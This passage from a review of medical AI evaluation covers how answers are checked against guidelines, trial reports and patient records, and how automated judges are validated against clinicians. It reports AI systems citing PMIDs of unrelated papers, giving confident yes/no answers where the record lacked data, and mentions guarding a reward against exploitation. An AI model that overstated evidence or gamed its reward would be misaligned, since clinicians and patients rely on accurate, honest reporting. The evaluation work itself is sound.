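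The low scores are partly due to the prompts, which asked the models to interpret the case and did not ask for sources. A model could therefore reach the right conclusion and still lose these points. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the criteria because a named source lets a clinician verify the basis for a recommendation. They also note that the expected sources are mostly Chinese guidelines and consensus statements, so an answer based on an equivalent international guideline may have received no credit.

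## Testing claims whose source is only implied

Many claims in an ordinary answer have no citation and match no criterion in a scoring key. To test such a claim, an evaluator has to supply the source that the answer leaves out.

Software usually searches a collection that the evaluator trusts, such as a set of guidelines or the patient's record, and a judge then compares the claim with whatever the search returns. If an answer advises checking kidney function before starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, the search might return a guideline passage that recommends this, and the judge would mark the claim as supported. A doctor reading the answer would still be unable to trace the claim unless the software added the passage to the answer.

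### Searching a single trial report

The search is easiest when the evaluator already knows which document should contain the evidence. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, where they asked GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 to rate the risk of bias in 97 clinical trials of mental health programs. The models used RoB 2, a tool from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews. A reviewer using RoB 2 answers questions in five areas, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, and then gives a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

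Each model read the text of the trial report and explained its answers, so the report is the implied source of every explanation. The check works as follows:

1. Split the report into chunks of 1,400 characters, each overlapping the next by 200.
2. Combine the RoB 2 question, the model's answer and its explanation into one search query.
3. Rank the chunks with BM25, a formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones, and keep the top five.
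4. Have GPT-5 read those five chunks and return "supported", "contradicted", "not found" or "out of scope", with a quotation from the report.

Between 60% and 65% of the answers had support. Liang and colleagues count "contradicted" and "not found" as hallucinations, which gives a rate of 34% to 37%. The models still agreed with Cochrane's human reviewers 93% to 98% of the time in three of the five areas and 78% to 83% in the other two, when answers were merged into two categories. (The paper's abstract gives 90% to 98%, which does not match the results for those two areas.) GPT-5 matched the reviewers on every overall rating, but the support rate for those ratings was 37 points lower than the agreement rate.

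The judge found no support for a third of the answers, but this does not show that the models invented them. Support rose on all eight health topics when the judge received three chunks instead of one, and again when it received five. The test did not go beyond five, so more chunks might have raised support further. Some correct answers also have no passage that could support them. For example, RoB 2 allows the answer "no information", but five extracts cannot show that a whole report lacks the information. GPT-5 was also the only judge for the main results, including those for its own answers.

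The method seems to detect real differences in quality. When GPT-5 redid the ratings with minimal reasoning, its support rate fell from 65.5% to 55.9%, although the search worked about as well as before.

### Checking and correcting answers against guidelines

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that checks answers against a small library of cancer guidelines and corrects them. GPT-4o first answers a question from retrieved passages and splits its answer into single facts. For each fact, the software retrieves the seven closest passages from the library again. GPT-4o labels the fact true or false, rewrites it if it is false, and repeats the check for up to three rounds before rewriting the whole answer.

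Running a new search for each fact worked better than reusing the passages found for the original question. The system also treats the question as a source. Otherwise it might reject a patient's age as false because no guideline mentions it.

Medical experts reviewed the results on 215 questions. The neurology questions came from an earlier study and had their own sources.

| Questions | Number | False facts caught | "False" verdicts that experts confirmed | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
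|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer (used to tune the system) | 50 | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a hospital tumor board | 40 | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

The main system detected 50% of hallucinations on the questions used for tuning, 38% on the second set and 25% on the tumor board cases. The paper's abstract reports a detection rate of up to 80%, but that figure comes from a different model, MedGemma, on the tuning questions. All of these rates are based on only a few hallucinations, which made up 1% to 2% of the facts in these sets.

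Another limitation is that the judge must label every fact "true" or "false", even when the guidelines don't mention it. This matters little when the questions come from the guidelines, as most of these did. But the guidelines had no ready-made answers for the tumor board cases, and there the system wrongly flagged some correct facts and turned 17% of those into false ones. It still improved far more of these answers than it harmed, though it had to generate and process about ten times as much text.

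### Questions that the literature may not answer

Doctors also ask questions that no guideline covers. *Introducing Answered with Evidence* (Baldwin, Dinh and colleagues, 2025) compared three sources of answers to 2,972 questions that doctors and researchers had sent to the company Atropos Health. Two, System and Perplexity, search published research. The third, Alexandria, is a library of studies based on health records and insurance claims. Atropos Health owns Alexandria, and all five authors work for the company.

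For each answer, a language model judged whether the retrieved material directly answers the question, whether it is at least related to the question, and whether the answer relies only on that material. An answer that passes all three tests gets a green badge. The badge is yellow if the answer relies only on the retrieved material, and that material is related to the question but does not directly answer it. All other answers get a red badge.

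Alexandria earned a green badge on 50.1% of the questions, System on 44.6%, and Perplexity on 21.3% of the 1,739 questions it received. At least one of Alexandria and System earned a green badge on 70.2% of the questions.

The comparison may favor the company's library because of where the test questions came from, as well as because of the authors' employment. Alexandria consists of studies the company produced to answer earlier questions from its clients, and the test questions came from those clients too. Some of the test questions may therefore have prompted the studies that answered them, so a fair test would use questions from other sources.

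Each badge is also based only on comparing an answer with the material its own system retrieved, so two systems could give opposite answers and both earn green. Alexandria and System both earned green on 22% of the questions in the comparison, close to the 20% to 22% expected if their badges were unrelated. Well-studied questions should earn green from both more often than that. The two sources may cover very different material, or the badges may be very noisy, and it is hard to tell which because the study used only one judge.

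The yellow badge is still a useful idea, because it separates a gap in the evidence from an answer that goes beyond its evidence.

### What "no evidence found" can mean

In their September 2026 taxonomy of errors, Huang and colleagues investigated where this kind of check goes wrong. They took claims from chatbot answers about mental health and pregnancy in which clinicians had already marked errors. For each claim, software retrieved ten passages from a collection of 30.3 million from PubMed, textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. GPT-5.4 then labeled the claim "supported", "refuted", "no evidence" or "ambiguous".

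**A "no evidence" verdict may mean that the search failed.** When the same judge checked the same claims against the same collection, 26% came back as "no evidence" with MedCPT, a widely used medical search model, and 8% with Qwen3, a newer general-purpose one. Most of the difference went to "supported", which rose from 65% to 78%, while "refuted" rose only from 5% to 7%.

To find out what was wrong with the passages, Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rate 200 of them from each search model on five qualities:

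| Quality of the passage | MedCPT | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns the same drug, condition or procedure as the claim | 36.5% | 56.5% |
| Matches the claim's patients and circumstances | 7.5% | 27% |
| Comes from a strong source, such as a guideline or large trial | 38% | 53.5% |
| Affirms or contradicts the claim | 18.5% | 42% |
| Has enough surrounding text to make sense | 96.5% | 95.5% |
| All five | 2% | 14.5% |

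The hardest part was retrieving passages that matched the patients and circumstances in the claim. For a claim about temporarily lowering a dose of Prozac, one retrieved passage was about raising antidepressant doses in patients who had not responded to a medium dose. A judge that reads such a passage and answers "no evidence" is right about the passage, but there may still be good evidence for the claim elsewhere.

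**The collection may lack the source,** in which case no search model can find it. The researchers checked their collection for the evidence documents supplied with four fact-checking datasets. It contained 90% of the documents for SciFact, which uses scientific abstracts, but only 42% for HealthVer and 14% for CovidFact, which relies on web sources.

Searching a larger collection does not necessarily catch more errors. When the team switched to live Google searches, the share of clinicians' errors that the system caught fell from 26% to between 15% and 17%. One answer had treated dizziness on standing as another name for orthostatic hypotension, which is a drop in blood pressure on standing and does not always cause dizziness. GPT-5.4 refuted the claim when it searched the medical collection, which contained the definition. The Google results included a hospital web page that put "orthostatic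 hypotension" in parentheses after "feeling dizzy when standing up", and with those results GPT-5.4 marked the claim as supported.

**The studies may disagree.** In HealthVer, 477 of 1,851 claims (26%) have some evidence for them and some against. If the search returns studies on only one side, the judge will give a confident verdict that a different search might reverse. The "ambiguous" label records the conflict if both sides appear among the ten passages.

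An evaluator could decide to treat every claim without clear support as an error. Huang and colleagues report what happens on 225 sentences, 86 of which contained errors that clinicians had confirmed:

| Labels treated as errors | Erroneous sentences caught | Flagged sentences that were erroneous |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 26% | 56% |
| Refuted or no evidence | 42% | 47% |
| Refuted, no evidence or ambiguous | 56% | 47% |

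The broadest rule catches twice as many errors as the narrowest, but over half of the sentences it flags contain no error. Flagging sentences at random would be right 38% of the time in this sample. In the full dataset, clinicians marked errors in about 2% of sentences, and the published scores imply that about 3% of the sentences the broadest rule flagged contained errors.

A sentence can be wrong even when every claim in it is rated "supported". GPT-5.4 found support for every claim in 38 of the 86 erroneous sentences. An evaluator should report "no evidence" as a separate category and run a second kind of search on those claims before counting any of them against the model.

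### Claims about a particular patient

The implied source for a statement that a patient's potassium was 5.8 on Tuesday is the patient's health record, since guidelines don't contain data on individual patients. The record may hold years of notes, test results and prescriptions.

*VeriFact* checks a machine-written summary of a hospital stay against the patient's earlier notes. It splits both into sentences or single facts and stores those from the notes in a searchable database. For each claim in the summary, it retrieves the most relevant facts from that database. A judge then labels the claim "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed" and explains why.

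"Not addressed" needs careful reading here too. If the notes do not mention an allergy, the patient may have none, or nobody may have asked.

The 2025 ArchEHR-QA competition instead had systems cite the record themselves. Each system received a patient's question, a clinician's rewording of it, and the numbered sentences of a clinical note, and had to write a short answer that cited those sentences by number. The organizers' answer key classes each note sentence as essential, supplementary or not relevant.

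Half of the overall score was "factuality", an F1 score for how well the cited sentences match the essential ones. Precision is the share of cited sentences that are essential, and recall is the share of essential sentences that the answer cites. The other half was "relevance", which measures the quality of the answer's text.

*SzegedAI at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Nagy, Nyerges and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that finished eleventh. The team's best system combined several prompts to Gemini with a conventional classifier. It scored 0.67 for factuality on the practice cases but only 0.47 on the test cases, probably because there were few practice cases to learn from. A system that used a single prompt to generate the answer and its citations together also scored 0.47.

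The single prompt scored 0.63 on AlignScore, which estimates whether one text is consistent with another, while the combined system scored 0.20. Good citations evidently did not ensure that the text agreed with the evidence.

The team's own prompt contains an example of this, about the man with the emergency aortic operation whose case Kovács and colleagues also used. The model answer gives the rupture as the cause of his aneurysm and cites the first sentence of the note, which states only that he arrived for emergency repair of a ruptured aneurysm. The cited sentence is highly relevant, so the citation would probably score well, but the claim reverses cause and effect.

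### The right patient, visit and time

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scores these properties separately. The benchmark, developed mainly at the data company Scale AI, has 750 cases based on real hospital records with identifying details removed. In one type of case, the system has to determine whether an intensive care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. The system does its own search of the record and answers "yes", "no", "indeterminate: lack of data" or "indeterminate: medically ambiguous".

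Two scores measure **citation precision**:

- the share of cited record identifiers that appear in material the system retrieved
- the share of claims that the cited evidence supports

Two more measure **evidence coverage**:

- the share of required parts of the record that the system searched
- the share of required findings that its report addresses

A claim counts as supported only if the evidence comes from the right patient and the right encounter (one hospital stay or visit) and fits the claim's timing. Suppose a report states that the patient's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, rose to 2.1 after the scan. The cited value might belong to another patient, to the same patient's admission last year, or to the time between the order for the scan and the scan itself. In all three cases the number exactly matches a real record but doesn't support the claim, and a judge that saw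 only the number and the name of the test would pass it.

The table shows four of the sixteen systems tested:

| System | Cited records it had retrieved | Claims supported | Required sources searched | Required findings addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 97.1% | 84.8% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.5% | 88.4% | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 99.7% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 76.7% |
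| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9% | 90.3% | 68.9% | 60.4% |

The systems score almost the same in the first column because almost none of them cited records they had not retrieved. Rankings differ across the other columns. Claude Opus 5 addressed more of the required findings than any other system but had one of the lowest shares of supported claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro supported a slightly larger share of its claims but left out about 40% of what its reports should have covered, which a precision score alone would not show.

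Unsupported claims were three to five times as likely to be unverifiable as contradicted, so the systems more often went beyond their evidence than misread it. Claim support depended more on the software that ran the model than on how often the model answered correctly. All five systems that ran on OpenAI's Codex software scored above 96%. GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model that served as judge, ranked only fourth of those five, which is some evidence against favoritism.

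The cases also have a second implied source, the guideline or policy that sets the standard for the answer. Most of the policy documents the systems cited applied to the case, but the systems missed 30% to 59% of the documents that applied.

Coverage includes searches that find nothing. A system gets credit for looking in the right place for the right patient and dates even when the result is empty, because an empty result may show that the evidence is missing. Systems often ignored this kind of evidence. In one case, a patient with liver disease and fluid in the abdomen had no record of a test of that fluid, so nobody could confirm or rule out an infection. The right answer was "lack of data", but thirteen of the sixteen systems gave a definite yes or no, and seven of them stated that the patient had no such infection.

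### Evidence that supports a claim and evidence the model used

Retrieve-then-verify looks for evidence after a claim has been made, so a verdict of "supported" doesn't show where the model got the claim. In the atomic fact-checking study, the passages for each fact come from a new search after GPT-4o has written its answer. Like the citations that MedCite adds afterward, these passages can be correct without being faithful, meaning that they can support a claim even if the model didn't use them to produce it.

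These passages are still useful for checking the answer. GPT-4o ranked the correct passage for a fact first in 75% of cases and in its top three in 92%. The display is a problem if it implies that the passage explains why the model gave its advice.

Finding out what the model relied on requires an experiment that alters the evidence and runs the model again. Suppose an answer states that dapagliflozin reduces hospital admissions and cites the DAPA-HF report, which was among the passages the model received. There are at least three changes to try:

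| Change to the evidence | Result if the model relied on the report | Result if it relied on memory |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the report | The claim disappears or becomes vaguer | The claim stays, perhaps with another citation |
| Alter the report so that the drug has no effect | The claim changes to match | The claim stays the same |
| Copy words from the claim into an unrelated passage | The citation stays on the report | The citation may move to the altered passage |

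Wallat and colleagues used the third change, as did Khan and Bhuyan. That change tests how the model selects a citation, whereas the first two test where the claim comes from.

Removing a report and running the model once is not enough to show whether a claim depended on that report. The model can repeat the claim because another passage supports it, and its wording and citations vary from run to run. An evaluator needs repeated runs, with the original evidence for comparison. Chatrath and colleagues log every search, which is of more limited help. The logs can rule out records that the model never opened, but they cannot prove that it used the records it did open.

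### Fifteen planted errors

Ahmed and colleagues tried the second kind of change on their knowledge graph system by planting 15 clinical errors in the evidence and looking for them in the model's answers. The model resisted 12 of the errors, partly adopted one and adopted two. They report this as 80% resistance, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 96%.

The model's resistance is good for patient safety but less reassuring as a test of faithfulness, because in 12 cases it did not follow the altered evidence. The model may have rejected that evidence because it conflicted with other statements from the graph, or it may have answered from memory. Answering from memory can protect against planted errors, but it would also make the model resist a genuine change, such as a new trial that overturns old advice. Planting true findings from after the model's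 training would help to distinguish a model that weighs its evidence from one that relies on memory.

Ahmed and colleagues also claim that all 15 errors were detectable by following the citations. They reason that a planted error still carries the identifier of a real paper, so a reader who opens the paper will find that it contradicts the answer. This is an advantage over an answer without sources, but the 100% figure needs several qualifications.

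Twelve of the errors never affected an answer, so a doctor reading those answers had nothing to detect. Only the other three test whether a reader could trace an error back from an answer. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as 29%.

The claim also needs a citation, and most of the system's claims had no PMID. The cited paper then has to address the claim somewhere the reader will look. In the 200-claim audit, nearly half of the abstracts were neutral on the claim, and a doctor who read only such an abstract would find no disagreement.

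Readers have to open a cited paper to see that it contradicts the answer. A doctor who checked one citation in ten at random would miss a given error 90% of the time, however clearly the source contradicted it. A direct test of whether citations help clinicians catch errors would plant errors in cited and uncited answers, then count how many the clinicians caught in the time they normally have.

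## Validating the scores against expert review

Most traceability scores depend on an automated judge, so they are only as reliable as its verdicts. Researchers test a judge by having clinicians label a sample of the same claims and sources, then comparing the clinicians' labels with the judge's.

### Designing the comparison

Suppose a judge has marked 9,000 claims as supported and 1,000 as unsupported, and an evaluator can have clinicians label 400 of them. A random sample would contain only about 40 of the unsupported verdicts, too few to estimate how reliable those verdicts are. The evaluator can instead draw 200 of each kind, but must then weight the results by each verdict's share of the full set. If the clinicians confirm 95% of the "supported" verdicts and 70% of the "unsupported" ones, raw agreement in the sample is 82.5%, while weighted agreement is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70%, or 92.5%.

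Three other conditions matter:

- **Blind review:** the clinicians label each case before they see the judge's verdict, since a plausible verdict could sway them.
- **At least two reviewers per case:** their disagreements show how much of the judge's apparent error could be uncertainty in the labels.
- **Held-out data:** nobody has used the cases to write the judge's prompt, choose the model or set its cutoff.

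Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, only partly met the last condition. They trained a small medical model with a reward for claims that its cited evidence supports. An entailment classifier calculated the reward, and a different model, GPT-5.5, evaluated the finished system, so the system could not score well just by exploiting the classifier's quirks. But the researchers chose the classifier's cutoff by trying several on 200 labeled pairs, and they used the same pairs to calculate the precision (87.5%) and recall (84.2%) they report for that cutoff. Both figures would probably be slightly lower on new pairs.

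### Why 90% agreement can hide a poor judge

Suppose a judge and an expert each label 100 claims, disagree on ten of them, and call the same number supported overall. What the 90% agreement means depends on how many claims are supported:

| | Each calls 50 claims supported | Each calls 90 claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "supported" | 45 | 85 |
| Both say "unsupported" | 45 | 5 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
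| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80 | (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44 |
| Unsupported claims that the judge catches | 45 of 50 | 5 of 10 |

In the second case, the judge misses half of the claims that the expert considers unsupported, which are the ones an evaluator most wants to find. Kappa reflects this better than raw agreement. But kappa also depends on the mix of cases, so the same judge can get a higher kappa on a sample with extra unsupported claims than on ordinary answers. It is safest to report the full table of verdicts, so that readers can calculate the measures they need.

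### Five validations

| Study | What the experts labeled | Experts | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 284 pairs of statements and sources | Three doctors | 88% with the doctors' consensus |
| Zhang and colleagues | 70 pairs of claims and quotations | Two of the study's authors | Kappa 0.86 and 0.81 |
| Chen and colleagues | 300 cited claims | Two physicians | 91.3%, kappa 0.82 |
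| Wang and colleagues | Statements and single citations | Medical doctors | Kappa 0.18 to 0.62 for statements and 0.19 to 0.54 for citations, depending on the judge |
| *VeriFact* | Claims about hospital patients | Clinicians | 92.7% on sentences, 88.8% on single facts |

These figures are not a ranking of judges, because the tasks, labels and samples all differ.

The 284 pairs in SourceCheckup came from GPT-4's answers to 72 questions. Each doctor recorded whether the judge's verdict on a pair was correct. The doctors therefore saw the verdict first and may have accepted some they would not have reached on their own.

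Wu and colleagues conclude that the judge does as well as experts, since its 88% agreement with the consensus is higher than the 85% average agreement between doctors. That comparison favors the judge, because a consensus of three doctors is less noisy than one doctor's opinion. A fairer comparison uses the judge's agreement with each doctor, which was 81%, 85% and 88%. These figures also average about 85%, so the conclusion holds, at least for doctors who had seen the verdict.

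The researchers also found no statistically significant difference between the judge's labels and the doctors' (p = 0.21). This is weak evidence of agreement, because the test compares only the overall support rates, and two raters can have the same rate while disagreeing about many claims. For example, in the quotation study by Zhang and colleagues, two judges found full support for 76.9% and 76.3% of gpt-5.4's quoted claims, but the kappa between them was 0.62, which implies that they disagreed on about 14% of the claims.

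In a further check, doctors reviewed 110 statements from GPT-4 with web search that the judge had marked as unsupported, and they agreed on 105. The judge was evidently seldom wrong when it marked a statement as unsupported. The sample included only statements marked this way, so it cannot show how many unsupported statements the judge missed. On 100 pairs from another company's model, Claude v2.1, the judge agreed with the doctors 89% of the time, so there was little sign that GPT-4 was biased toward its own answers.

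In the quotation study, Zhang and colleagues chose 30 pairs that the judge had labelled fully supported, 30 partially supported and 10 neither. The two annotators did not see the judge's labels. They agreed with each other about as well as the judge agreed with them (kappa 0.85). This is a strong result for such a small sample, though both annotators co-wrote the study.

Every disagreement went the same way, with the judge stricter than the annotator. Both annotators accepted all 30 "fully supported" verdicts, but one would have given full support to 4 of the 30 "partially supported" claims and the other to 5. This matters because, across the fourteen models, the judge rated 43% of quoted claims as partially supported. If its errors were the same in the full set, the annotators' standard would change the results as follows:

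| Quoted claims with full support | Judge | Estimate for the two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| All fourteen models | 55% | 61% to 63% |
| gpt-5.4 | 77% | 80% to 81% |
| claude-opus-5 | 38% | 46% to 48% |

The gap between gpt-5.4 and claude-opus-5 would shrink from 39 points to about 33, and the order would stay the same. These estimates are rough, since 4 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from 5% to 30%.

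**MedAgent-R1.** GPT-5.5 and the physicians disagreed mostly about claims that need one step of medical inference. Physicians accepted 82% of these, compared with 68% for GPT-5.5. In one example, the claim is that a patient whose eGFR (estimated kidney function, where lower is worse) is 72 needs no dose adjustment, and the source states that the drug is not recommended below 30. The source does not rule out a reduced dose at some level above 30, so GPT-5.5's stricter reading is defensible. A physician who knows the drug can fill the gap from memory, but the attribution test does not allow reviewers to do this.

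The physicians found 29.9% of claims unsupported for a version of the model trained only to give correct answers, and 5.2% for the final version. GPT-5.5's figures were 31.8% and 4.7%. The two sets of figures are close but not directly comparable. GPT-5.5's figures cover the full test set and include claims without a citation as unsupported, whereas the physicians saw only cited claims, in a sample that deliberately included extra unsupported ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the oversampling and rely only on the direction and size of the gap between the two versions.

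In MedCite, Wang and colleagues compared eight possible judges with doctors on two questions: whether a statement's citations fully support it, and whether a single citation supports at least part of it. The doctors agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.83 on the first question and 0.66 on the second.

| Judge | Kappa, whole statement | Kappa, single citation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with each other | 0.83 | 0.66 |
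| Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| UltraMedical | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| SciFive-MedNLI | 0.26 | 0.19 |

The researchers say their automatic evaluation correlates well with expert judgment. That seems generous, because even the best judge for each question agreed with the doctors much less than the doctors agreed with each other. Choosing the best of eight judges on the same labels also makes the winner look slightly better than it is. All of these models are old, but the ones specialized in medicine, UltraMedical and SciFive-MedNLI, did worst on single citations, so medical training evidently does not guarantee a good judge.

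The judges in the quotation study and MedAgent-R1 were stricter than the experts, but in the 2025 BioGen contest the Llama-3.3 judge accepted far more citations than the experts did. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an automated score is a conservative estimate.

### Correcting a support rate for the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, an evaluator can correct the score. The calculation uses two properties of the judge:

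- **Sensitivity:** another name for the judge's recall, the share of truly supported claims that it accepts.
- **Specificity:** the share of truly unsupported claims that it marks as unsupported.

The observed support rate includes the supported claims that the judge recognized and the unsupported claims that it wrongly passed:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

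Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge finds support for 70% of claims, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. The corrected rate is (0.70 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.55 / 0.75, or about 73%. The change is small because the judge wrongly rejects about 7 in every 100 claims and wrongly passes 4, so the errors partly offset each other.

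The judge's errors cancel out only at some rates. For the same judge, an observed rate of 25% corrects to 13%, and one of 90% corrects to 100%. An imperfect judge therefore makes good and bad systems look more alike than they are.

The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on how accurately sensitivity and specificity are estimated, and the specificity estimate is usually less precise because samples contain few unsupported claims. If experts found 40 unsupported claims and the judge caught 34, the estimated specificity is 85%, but the true value could plausibly lie between 71% and 93%. The corrected rate would then range from 67% to 76%, even with the sensitivity known exactly.

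If the evaluator chose the sample by the judge's verdict, as in the earlier example with 200 cases of each kind, the unweighted labels give the share of each verdict that experts confirm, rather than sensitivity and specificity. The corrected rate can be calculated more directly from these shares. Of the 90% that the judge marked as supported, 95% were supported, and of the 10% that it marked as unsupported, 30% were supported. The corrected rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30%, or 88.5%.

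A judge's error rates also depend on the kinds of citation errors in the answers. A judge may easily reject a paper from an unrelated field but often accept a trial of the right drug in the wrong patients. An evaluator who measured specificity on the first kind of error would correct the score by the wrong amount if the answers mostly contained the second.

### The neurologists' ratings in the Provenance Gap study

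Experts can read whole answers and rate how verifiable they seem, instead of labeling claims one at a time. Ahmed and colleagues used whole-answer ratings to compare GPT-4.1 on its own with GPT-4.1 supplied with statements and PMIDs from their knowledge graph.

Three neurologists from the university hospital in Göttingen rated the answers from 1 to 5 on verifiability, usefulness for a decision, precision about timing, safety for a non-specialist, and completeness. To save the neurologists' time, only automated judges rated the third arm of the study, in which the model was given guideline text. The paper calls all three raters board-certified, although one was in the first year of specialist training.

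| Rater | Answers reviewed | Verifiability, model alone | Verifiability, knowledge graph | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior neurologist | 36 | 2.35 | 4.00 | +1.65 |
| First-year trainee | 72 | 3.03 | 3.69 | +0.67 |
| Neuromuscular specialist | 11 | 2.50 | 3.80 | +1.30 |

All three differences in verifiability were statistically significant. The two senior raters also rated the graph's answers significantly more useful for making a decision, by 0.85 and 0.80 points. The other differences were positive but not significant. A medical informatician also rated answers, but gave the same score every time on four of the five qualities, so the researchers left those ratings out of the main analysis.

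The result is in the expected direction, because the graph's answers contained PMIDs and the others had almost none. The review was hardly blind, however. The researchers removed the systems' names, but a rater who knew the project could recognize the graph's answers from the PMIDs and the gold, silver and bronze labels. All three neurologists co-authored the study.

The neuromuscular specialist had also refined 22 of the scenarios. To limit the overlap, the researchers had her rate only answers about one pair of diseases, CIDP and Guillain-Barré syndrome. Her work on the scenarios is probably a smaller problem than the co-authorship, since both systems answered the same questions. Raters from another hospital with no part in the project would have avoided both problems.

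The ratings also seem to measure something broader than traceability. On the raters' scale, 1 means no claims are traceable, 3 means about half have a source, and 5 means all do, but the trainee gave the answers without PMIDs an average of 3.03. Perhaps the raters gave credit when an answer named a guideline, or when they knew a claim was well documented.

The trainee also took points off the graph's answers for citing common knowledge, such as standard treatments. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that experienced specialists don't need citations for such facts, and that citations help general practitioners most. This may be true, but it doesn't fit the ratings well. The two senior neurologists, who needed the citations least, favored the graph more than the trainee did, and no general practitioner took part.

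The two senior neurologists both rated 11 of the answers. Their weighted kappa for verifiability, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.79). Their ratings of safety for a non-specialist had a correlation of −0.09. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that senior clinicians hold different views of what a non-specialist can safely do. But with only 11 answers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.54, so the apparent disagreement may be due to chance.

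In her comments, the specialist flagged two cited papers as irrelevant. In the separate audit of 200 claims, GPT-4.1 labeled all seven claims that cited them "neutral". The researchers treat this agreement as independent confirmation of both reviews, but it is weak evidence because GPT-4.1 also gave that label to claims that cited relevant papers.

### Judges with and without a citation audit

Ahmed and colleagues also had three inexpensive models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku) rate the answers from all three arms on the same five qualities. In the first round, the judges received only the scenario and the answer. In the second, they also received an audit listing how many PMIDs the answer contained and whether each was real and relevant.

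| | First round | With the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability, knowledge graph | 4.59 | 4.65 |
| Verifiability, guideline text | 4.58 | 1.43 |
| Verifiability, model alone | 4.34 | 1.38 |
| Agreement between judges (Krippendorff's alpha) | −0.09 | 0.89 |

Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale as kappa but works with any number of raters, and a negative value means agreement is worse than chance. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that judges without outside data measure how well referenced a text looks, not whether the references are valid.

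The second round is weaker evidence for this than the jump in alpha suggests, because the instructions largely determined the scores. Judges were told to treat the audit as ground truth, giving a 1 or 2 to answers with no PMIDs or mostly irrelevant ones, and a 4 or 5 to answers with mostly real and relevant PMIDs. Their agreement of 0.89 therefore mainly shows that they can follow a rule. According to the paper's discussion, only the audit was new in this round, but the supplement lists the scoring instruction as a second change.

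The first round is more informative. Under the judges' rubric, an answer without citations should get a 1, but the judges gave the model on its own 4.34 even though it produced almost no PMIDs. Missing citations can be detected without PubMed, so the judges failed to apply the rubric as well as lacking outside data. The judges were small, cheap models even when the study came out, and current ones might do better.

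The low alpha also needs careful interpretation. When nearly every score is a 4 or a 5, chance agreement is high, so alpha can fall to zero even if the judges are usually within a point of each other.

The experiment also does not support the paper's claim to be the first demonstration that model judges cannot detect fabricated citations, because almost none of the answers contained any. The graph's PMIDs were all real, and the other two arms had hardly any PMIDs to check. A direct test would use answers like those Claude Opus 4.6 wrote when told to cite PMIDs, where most of the PMIDs belonged to papers in other fields. The judges could rate these answers first without help, then with the audit but no scoring instruction, and finally with the cited abstracts.

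### Two conflicting correlations

The same paper gives two different figures for how well the judges' verifiability ratings match the clinicians' in the round with the audit. One is a rank correlation of 0.73, from "46–47" cases, and the other is 0.25, from 72 cases. Ahmed and colleagues cite the first when recommending model judges for screening verifiability, and the second when arguing that such judges cannot replace clinicians.

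The two figures use ratings from different pairs of clinicians. The 0.73 is based on 36 ratings from one senior neurologist and 11 from the other. These add up to 47, so the 11 answers that both of them rated appear to be counted twice. The 0.25 covers 72 answers and uses ratings from the senior neurologist and the trainee. The senior neurologist rated only half of these answers, so the other half have only the trainee's rating.

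With the audit, the judges gave the graph's answers close to 5 and the others close to 1, so their scores did little more than identify the system. In that situation, the correlation depends almost entirely on how sharply the clinicians separated the two systems:

correlation ≈ d / √(d² + 4)

Here *d* is the difference between a clinician's average ratings for the two systems, divided by the spread of the ratings. It was 1.79 for the senior neurologist and 0.72 for the trainee, which gives correlations of about 0.67 and 0.34. The smaller difference the trainee saw between the systems can therefore explain most of the conflict. Neither figure shows whether the judges can tell a well-cited answer from a poorly cited one by the same system. To test that, the researchers would have to calculate the correlation separately for each system.

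On the 72 answers, the judges' ratings correlated slightly better with the clinicians' ratings without the audit (0.30) than with it (0.25). The audit made the judges agree with each other but did not increase their agreement with these two clinicians.

Similar averages can also be misleading here. On the smaller set, the judges' average verifiability score was 3.09 and the clinicians' was 3.17, but the judges gave very high and very low scores, while the clinicians' ratings were much closer together.

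### Expert review of real questions

Most of the questions in these validations came from researchers, exams or language models, and they are less messy than the ones working clinicians and patients ask. In June 2026, Feng and colleagues published an expert evaluation of clinical AI tools on real point-of-care questions. Zhang and colleagues cite it as an example of growing interest in how easily readers can verify an answer.

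Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, used 100 real questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts reviewed answers from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, each with and without retrieved documents. They made 80,502 judgments at three stages:

1. **Retrieval:** does each of the top 16 passages support an essential statement from the reference answer?
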